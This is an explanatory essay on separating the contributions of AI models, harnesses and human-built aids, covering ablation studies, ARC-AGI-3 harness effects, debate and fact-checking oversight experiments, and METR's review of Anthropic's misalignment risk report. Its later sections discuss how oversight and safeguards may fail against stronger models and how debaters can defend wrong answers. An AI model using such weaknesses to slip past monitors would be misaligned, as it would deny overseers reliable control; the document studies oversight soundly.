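Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler ways of using a language model to write programs. ShinkaEvolve maintains several populations of programs, chooses which ones to build on by quality and diversity, and switches between models. One simple method asks a model for up to 2,000 independent programs and keeps the best. The other, *sequential sampling*, asks for 20 programs, shows the model three chosen at random from those that ran successfully, and asks for 20 more.

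Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and tied it on two. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods on one problem cost more than $70. The result is therefore good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's complex pipeline has no large general advantage, but weak evidence about any single problem.

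The prompt had a clearer effect than the pipeline, but whether it helped depended on the method using it. ShinkaEvolve had done better at packing circles with expert hints, succeeding in all three runs with them and in one of three without, though chance alone would produce a split that favourable one time in five. But when Gideoni and colleagues gave the same hints to the simple methods, both did worse. The total radius of the circles, which should be as large as possible, fell from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling and from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints after watching that program's mistakes, and other methods make different mistakes.

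Changing the formulation of a problem helped every method equally. One bound concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both become permanently non-negative. Earlier researchers had built their candidate functions from four polynomials. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight, and rescaled them to keep the calculations stable. After this human reformulation, all three methods lowered the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, about 20 times the improvement from search within the original formulation. Narrowing the choice of solutions limited every method. When Gideoni and colleagues restricted the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

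The equal gains show no interaction, but there could still be one. If every method finds the best solution that a formulation allows, they all score the same, and the comparison cannot show which would do better on a harder search.

These experiments also don't show that the language model contributed little, because all three methods relied on Google's Gemini 2.5 models and there was no version without a language model. Gideoni and colleagues found that the elaborate pipeline, which is itself human engineering, added little, while the hints and the formulation could matter a great deal.

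### When changing the model matters most

*MLREF* offers evidence that the choice of language model can matter more than the mechanisms built around it. Its system writes rewards for simulated robots, as Eureka does, but builds them from a pool of reusable components. The language model analyses the task and earlier results, a step called reflection, and a separate procedure sets the weight of each component. Each ablation either removed one of these mechanisms or replaced the language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the older GPT-4o. The table gives each ablation's score as a percentage of the complete system's.

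| Change | Ant | Block stacking | Bottle cap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as the model | 86% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| No reflection | 77% | 18% | 65% | 53% |
| No weighting procedure | 94% | 14% | 84% | 64% |
| No pool | 92% | 27% | 100% | 73% |

Changing the model caused the largest average loss, 59% of the score. The four losses add up to 169%, so they cannot be shares of the credit. The parts evidently depend on each other, but no run changed two of them at once, so their interactions remain unmeasured.

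The average also depends heavily on one task. With GPT-4o, the success rate at removing a bottle cap fell from 98.7% to 4.1%, far below the rate after any other change. On the other two tasks, the version with GPT-4o kept 59% of the full score on average, about the same as the version without the pool and more than the versions without reflection or the weighting procedure. So the choice of model mattered more than the human-built mechanisms only on the bottle cap task. The comparison is also between a 2026 model and one from 2024, and a smaller difference between models would probably matter less.

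*MLREF*'s weighting procedure must also assign credit, because it decides which components of a reward are useful. It combines the language model's assessment with a correlation that measures how closely a component rises and falls with the robot's performance during training. This takes far less computation than testing every combination of components. But a component can rise because the robot is improving for other reasons, so the correlation is a reasonable guide for the next attempt but a poor measure of the component's effect.

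Human-built parts can also help some models more than others. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Apodex Discovery*, gave two OpenAI models the same set of biomedical data and tools for predicting new uses of drugs. The added data and tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 2.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 7.6.

The effect can even change direction from one model to another. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, studied the common rule that an agent should spend extra computation on a step when its model is uncertain. On a set of fact-checking tasks, the correlation between uncertainty and the benefit of extra computation was −0.16 with Phi-3.5 and +0.43 with Llama 3.1, so the rule would tend to pick the wrong steps for Phi-3.5 and the right ones for Llama 3.1. On tasks where the correlation was strong, reversing the direction of the rule cut the success rate by 23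 to 37 percentage points. A developer who measures a part's share of credit with one model may therefore learn very little about its share with the next.

### One model in two harnesses

A model's *harness* is the human-written software around it, including its prompts, tools and memory. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the benchmark's developer, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

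In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* credited the same two features with tripling the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for Astra's previous version, which ran in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort. Two of those levels, combined with the two harnesses, make a two-by-two design.

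| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

From the bottom right, lowering the effort reduces the score by 0.6 points, and going back to the standard harness reduces it by 35.9. These losses total 36.5 points, less than half of the 81.1-point gain over the top left. The interaction is −44.6, the opposite of the invented example. Either change alone can produce much of the gain that the other would. An investigator who ran ablations only on the best version would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters, even though raising it in the standard harness adds 45 points.

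Part of this interaction comes from the 100% cap on scores. Once the adapted harness has raised the score to 98%, more effort can add almost nothing. Harder games might show that effort matters in both harnesses.

The harness can also shrink the apparent difference between models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% in an adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, so its lead over Gemini shrinks from 20.5 points to 2.5. Comparing Astra's 100% with the 81.2% that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached in the standard harness would be even more misleading, because Astra scored lower than Claude in that harness.

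The model shares credit for the extra 29.7 points with the people who wrote the adapted harness. They supplied the memory, but most of what it stores is the model's own work, and a weaker model might have had little worth storing. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as a way to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one as a way to measure what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Judges run in harnesses too, so anyone comparing two judges has to decide whether to give them the same minimal interface or the tools built for each.

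### Seeds, tuning and a plan made in advance

The number of seeds should depend on the smallest effect that would change the conclusion. A few pilot runs give a rough standard deviation, which the formulas above convert into a number of runs per cell. Each of those runs needs to repeat every stage that involves chance. *MLREF* carried out each search three times, kept the best reward and trained five policies on it, so the spread among those policies reflects chance variation in training but not in the search.

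The winner of a search also needs a fresh test. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design *scaffolds*, short programs that combine several calls to a language model. The methods picked the best scaffolds using 30 competition problems, with three attempts at each. The accuracy of the chosen scaffolds fell by more than 10 percentage points on the next year's problems. A simple majority vote over several answers, which nobody had selected for its score, lost only about five points. With ten attempts per problem, the chosen scaffolds scored lower even on the problems used to select them, which shows that luck had helped them win. Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 attempts for a final score. To save money, they suggest giving every candidate a cheap test and retesting only the best, such as the top 20%.

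An average can hide which method usually wins. In an example from the same work, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine comparisons in ten. A report can show this by giving both the average and how often a single run of one method beats a single run of the other.

Every version of the system in a factorial design should be tuned equally, just as every replacement judge should. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve was not competitive at its default settings, so they adjusted it, while leaving their own simple methods mostly at sensible defaults. That makes the simple methods' results more convincing. Developers have more reason to do the reverse and tune only the complete system. In the invented example, suppose 10 of the complete system's 60 points came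 from tuning the other three versions never received. Without those points, the judge's apparent effect with captions would shrink from 20 points to 10, and the interaction from 18 to 8.

The investigator should also write down the analysis plan before seeing any scores, including the deciding comparison, the reference reward, the grouping of the human choices, the number of seeds and the length of training. The plan should also fix the scale, because an interaction can appear on one scale and vanish on another, and an investigator who chose the scale afterwards could report either result. If the complete system in the example had scored 48 instead of 60, the judge would have added 2 points with raw input and 8 with captions, for an interaction of 6 points. But both gains would have been 20%, so there would have been no interaction on a proportional scale.

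## What the tests mean for claims about AI-assisted oversight

Developers hope that AI can help people supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check unaided, a goal researchers call *scalable oversight*. An AI assistant might look up evidence, criticise an answer or argue one side of a debate before a person gives the verdict. The person is now the judge, so a correct verdict may depend partly on what that person already knew, on the assistant, and on tools that other people built.

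### Five conditions for a study

To separate these sources, researchers can give comparable groups the same questions under five conditions and measure the accuracy of each:

- a person alone ($P$)
- a person with the evidence the AI would show, but not its verdict or reasoning ($E$)
- the AI alone ($A$)
- a person with the AI's full help ($T$, for team)
- a person with a deliberately uninformative assistant ($U$)

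| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $T-P$ | The whole package, including any effect of simply having an assistant |
| $E-P$ | The evidence, including the work of whoever selected it |
| $T-E$ | The AI's verdict and reasoning, for someone who already has the evidence |
| $T-A$ | What the person adds to the AI |
| $U-P$ | The effect of having any assistant, such as taking more time or feeling more confident |
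| $T-U$ | The content of the help |

Claims that AI helps people usually rest on $T-P$, which equals $(E-P)+(T-E)$. A large $T-P$ can therefore come entirely from the evidence, even if the AI's verdict made people less accurate. Exceeding $P$ is also easy when the AI is better than the person, because someone could do it by copying all the AI's answers. A team shows *complementarity* if $T$ exceeds both $P$ and $A$.

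The uninformative assistant should look like the real one, and its comments should take as long to read. It could comment on a different question, though people may notice the mismatch, or make true but irrelevant remarks about the right question. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested the effect of belief more directly, by telling some participants that a system was adapting to their physiological signals when it did nothing.

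*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) shows why this condition matters, although it used language models in place of people. The models were right 45.0% of the time without explanations, 47.9% with real ones and 45.8% with placebo ones. One of the two models, GPT-4o, went from 36.7% without explanations to 43.3% with real ones, but it also reached 40.0% with placebo ones. None of these differences was statistically significant. With 240 verdicts for each kind of explanation, the margin of error on the overall difference is about nine points, so real explanations could still be modestly useful.

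### Debate with verified quotations

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The paper compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one of the answers, the wrong one half the time, and responds to questions.

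People had also built a tool that marked a debater's or consultant's quotation from the story as verified only if it matched the text exactly. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

| What the judge received | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People gained 28 points from debate ($T-P$) and 18 from consultancy. A consultant's recommendation is wrong half the time, so it carries no information by itself. The 18 points probably came from the parts of the story that people learned through the quotations and the consultant's account. Both formats had the quotation tool, so the other 10 points from debate seem to come from having an opponent, who can point out flaws and quote passages that the first debater left out.

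Khan and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo as the judge with parts of the debate removed. Accuracy was lowest with arguments and no quotations, higher with both, and highest with quotations alone. For this judge, $T-E$ was therefore negative. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because free text made it easier for a debater to defend a wrong answer.

The debaters chose which passages to quote, so the benefit of the quotations is not due to the tool alone. When human judges picked the wrong answer in a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. The experiment removed the quotations and their verification together, so it cannot separate the effect of the debaters' choices from that of the tool. Separating them would take two more conditions, one with the same quotations but no verification marks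 and one with verified passages drawn at random from the story. The experiment also had no human judges, so the tool's contribution to the 88% is unknown.

The closest result to an AI-alone baseline comes from a language model that could read the story, which scored 92.5%. People with debate did no better, so their result is not evidence of complementarity. This doesn't mean debate failed, because its purpose is to let people check answers from an AI they cannot trust.

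### Debate without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports debates without a hidden text or a quotation tool. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the debate, so the first choice measures $P$. In one version, the final question was about a related subject that the debate had not covered.

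| Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved people's answers in this study without a quotation tool, so such a tool cannot explain every benefit of debate. Consultancy produced no gain here, but it added 18 points in Khan and colleagues' study, where the consultant could quote a hidden story. This difference supports the view that Khan and colleagues' judges benefited from the story, although the two studies also used different models, questions and participants.

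Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than the gains make it look. The people who saw a debate on the same question started 10 points lower than those who had a consultant, so they had more room to improve. Afterwards the two groups were 8.9 points apart. The percentages imply 80 to 92 judges per group, and with groups that small the difference could easily be due to chance. And 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

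The results with AI judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues did not assign the models a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a conclusion more favourable to debate. It tests a narrower use, in which a weaker model labels rewards for a stronger one, and compares debate with consultancy and with showing the judge only the answer.

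### Evidence, explanations and verdicts

The clearest comparison of evidence with verdicts comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common verdict.

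On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore left the confident cases to the AI and sent the rest to people, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tested nine kinds of help, each with a separate group of people, on the cases where the AI was less confident. Individuals without help scored 69.3%. Those given search results and quotations selected by the AI scored 73.3%, the only significant improvement. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict greatly raised people's accuracy when the AI was right, to 86%, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. With only quotations and search results, people improved from 71.3% to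 79.3% on the sentences the AI had rated correctly and did no worse on the others.

A one-turn debate, in which the AI made a full case for each verdict, neither helped nor misled people. They may have ignored it, since it contained twice as much text as any other kind of help.

The AI still deserves credit for the quotations. It wrote the search queries and chose which passages to show, and search results without its selection brought no significant gain. But people had designed the steps it followed, and raters were told that quoted text was guaranteed to come from the web page, much like the verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates. So the study supports the claim that this AI could find useful evidence on hard cases, but not that people benefited from hearing its opinion.

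When Jain and colleagues combined the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who had seen the evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This is complementarity, because the combination was more accurate than either the AI or people alone. It is less certain how much of the last two points came from the evidence. The study with evidence took place later and was open to all earlier participants, so practice may have helped. In a third round, more experienced people working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Evidence no longer improved their verdicts on the difficult sentences, and those verdicts got worse when people saw the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence. The 62% threshold may also have slightly inflated all the combined scores, since the researchers chose it using the same sentences they tested on.

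### Catching the AI's mistakes

For oversight, the most important cases are those in which the AI is wrong. Let $a$ be the share of questions the AI gets right, $q_1$ the accuracy of assisted people on those questions, and $q_0$ their accuracy on the rest. Then

$$T=a\,q_1+(1-a)\,q_0$$

Help can raise $T$ by raising $q_1$ while lowering $q_0$, so people approve more of the AI's right answers but catch fewer of its mistakes.

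*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern on 3,957 questions, including some on spotting deception and recognising unsafe plans. In one condition, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table gives the percentage-point change in people's accuracy compared with no help. The last column gives the share of questions the AI would have to get right for the gains and losses to balance.

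| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | Balance point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | +7.3 | −16.1 | 69% |
| Smaller tasks (Gemini) | +11.5 | −14.4 | 56% |

Sonnet was right on 65% of the questions and Gemini on 63%, so overall accuracy changed little, falling from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with suggested answers and rising to 64.5% with smaller tasks. In both conditions, people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, they were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with suggested answers. Their accuracy in judging detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with smaller tasks.

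Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the kind of help may not explain the whole change. Both conditions also showed people the AI's answers, and no condition showed them evidence alone. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that showing them only evidence might have avoided much of the damage.

On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people. A low $T$ compared with $A$ on those sets may partly reflect the missing search tool.

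### METR and the source of low risk

A similar question arises when an AI developer reports that its models are safe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, to be low. Its argument combines three possible sources of safety: the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, they are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if they were.

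Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

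The reason for the low risk matters because developers are working hard to make models more capable. If limited capability explains most of it, a more capable model with the same training and safeguards could be far more dangerous. The risk might stay low for longer if the safeguards explained it. Two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from AI that automates research, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

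METR's attribution is an expert judgment, not a measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. An experiment could go further by testing weaker and stronger models, each with and without a safeguard. The effects of model strength and the safeguard would probably interact, because a monitor that easily catches a weak model may miss a strong one.

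### Whether the division of credit matters

Someone who runs a fact-checking service might reasonably ignore these tests. If people and AI together are right 91.3% of the time and the AI alone 87.7%, the combination is worth having, whoever deserves the credit. Every extra test condition costs money, and when the parts reinforce each other, how to divide the credit depends partly on convention. The service can find out whether the system still works by checking a sample of its verdicts every week.

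This argument is sound as long as somebody can check the sample. But scalable oversight is meant for tasks where nobody can, so developers have to predict a system's performance from its results on easier tasks. That prediction depends on which part of the system produced those results and whether that part will still be available on the harder tasks. Khan and colleagues' tool needs a text that contains the answer, and a debate about whether an untried engineering plan is safe has no such text. Jain and colleagues' evidence came from web pages, which may contain nothing about a new discovery. Language-model judges that depend on human-written reference answers have a similar problem.

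The AI's accuracy can also change. If the effects Shi and colleagues measured held on a task where Sonnet was right only half the time, its suggested answers would lower people's accuracy by 4.4 points, and people who could not check the answers would not notice.

A defender of the combination can reply that people will build new tools for new tasks. Khan and colleagues expect this, and suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. The disagreement is then about whether people can build trustworthy checks as fast as they hand new tasks to AI. They probably can in fields where software can do the checking, such as parts of mathematics and programming. It seems much harder for a question like whether a long plan has a hidden harmful purpose. Anyone who gives this reply also accepts that the tools deserve credit, since otherwise nobody would need to build new ones.

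### A transfer test

A *transfer test* measures how much of a benefit survives the move to a new task. It needs questions that the participants cannot check but the researchers can, for example because specialists spent weeks on them or later events settled them. It could work as follows:

1. The system's developers fix the AI, the prompts, the interface and any thresholds.
2. A second team chooses a field that the developers have not prepared for, and establishes the right answers independently.
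3. New participants work under the five conditions in both the old field and the new one.
4. The researchers repeat the assisted condition in the old field without the human-built aids, such as a quotation check.
5. In the new field, people first work without such aids. The developers then have a fixed number of hours to build replacements, and a fresh group tries them.

The table gives invented results.

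| Field | Human-built aids | Person alone | Person with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | 60% | 85% | 25 |
| Old | None | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| New | None | 55% | 64% | 9 |
| New | Replacements built in 100 hours | 55% | 76% | 21 |

Here the AI without the aids helps about as much in the new field as in the old one. But most of the original 25 points depended on the aids, and the developers needed 100 hours to restore most of the lost points. If they had been unable to build replacements, the system would have kept only 9 of its 25 points.

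The test needs enough questions that the AI gets wrong. Estimating people's accuracy on those questions to within five points either way takes about

$$\frac{1.96^2\times 0.25}{0.05^2}\approx 384$$

independent verdicts on AI mistakes. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the questions are a random sample, that means about 3,840 verdicts in each condition.

The existing transfer tests are partial, and their results are weak. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the gain from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant (p = 1.0), and the questions were on the same general topic. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) applied the fact-checking method of combining human and AI verdicts to many kinds of task. The combination was only 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone, and people were right where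 the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of questions. Shi and colleagues found a higher share, 12.7% for Sonnet, but could not reliably tell which questions these were. They fitted rules for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, then tested them on new questions, including two sets left out of the fitting entirely. Even when they picked the best rule for each of 260 combinations after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

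A stronger AI may be harder to oversee even within one kind of task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best but all four succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger. A transfer test should therefore vary the supervised AI's strength as well as the field.

### A reporting checklist

Authors can report the following, and reviewers can ask for whatever is missing:

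- accuracy under each of the five conditions, with a reason for any that the study left out
- who found, selected and verified the evidence, and which of those steps an AI performed
- accuracy on the questions the AI got right and on those it got wrong, with the number of each
- whether the AI had the same tools when it worked alone as when it helped people
- how the researchers assigned people to conditions, and how much practice people had
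- which data the researchers used to choose prompts, thresholds and the best method
- results on a field the developers had not prepared for, with and without human-built aids
- which claim the comparisons support, from "the verdicts depend on the AI" up to "the help works where nobody prepared the evidence"
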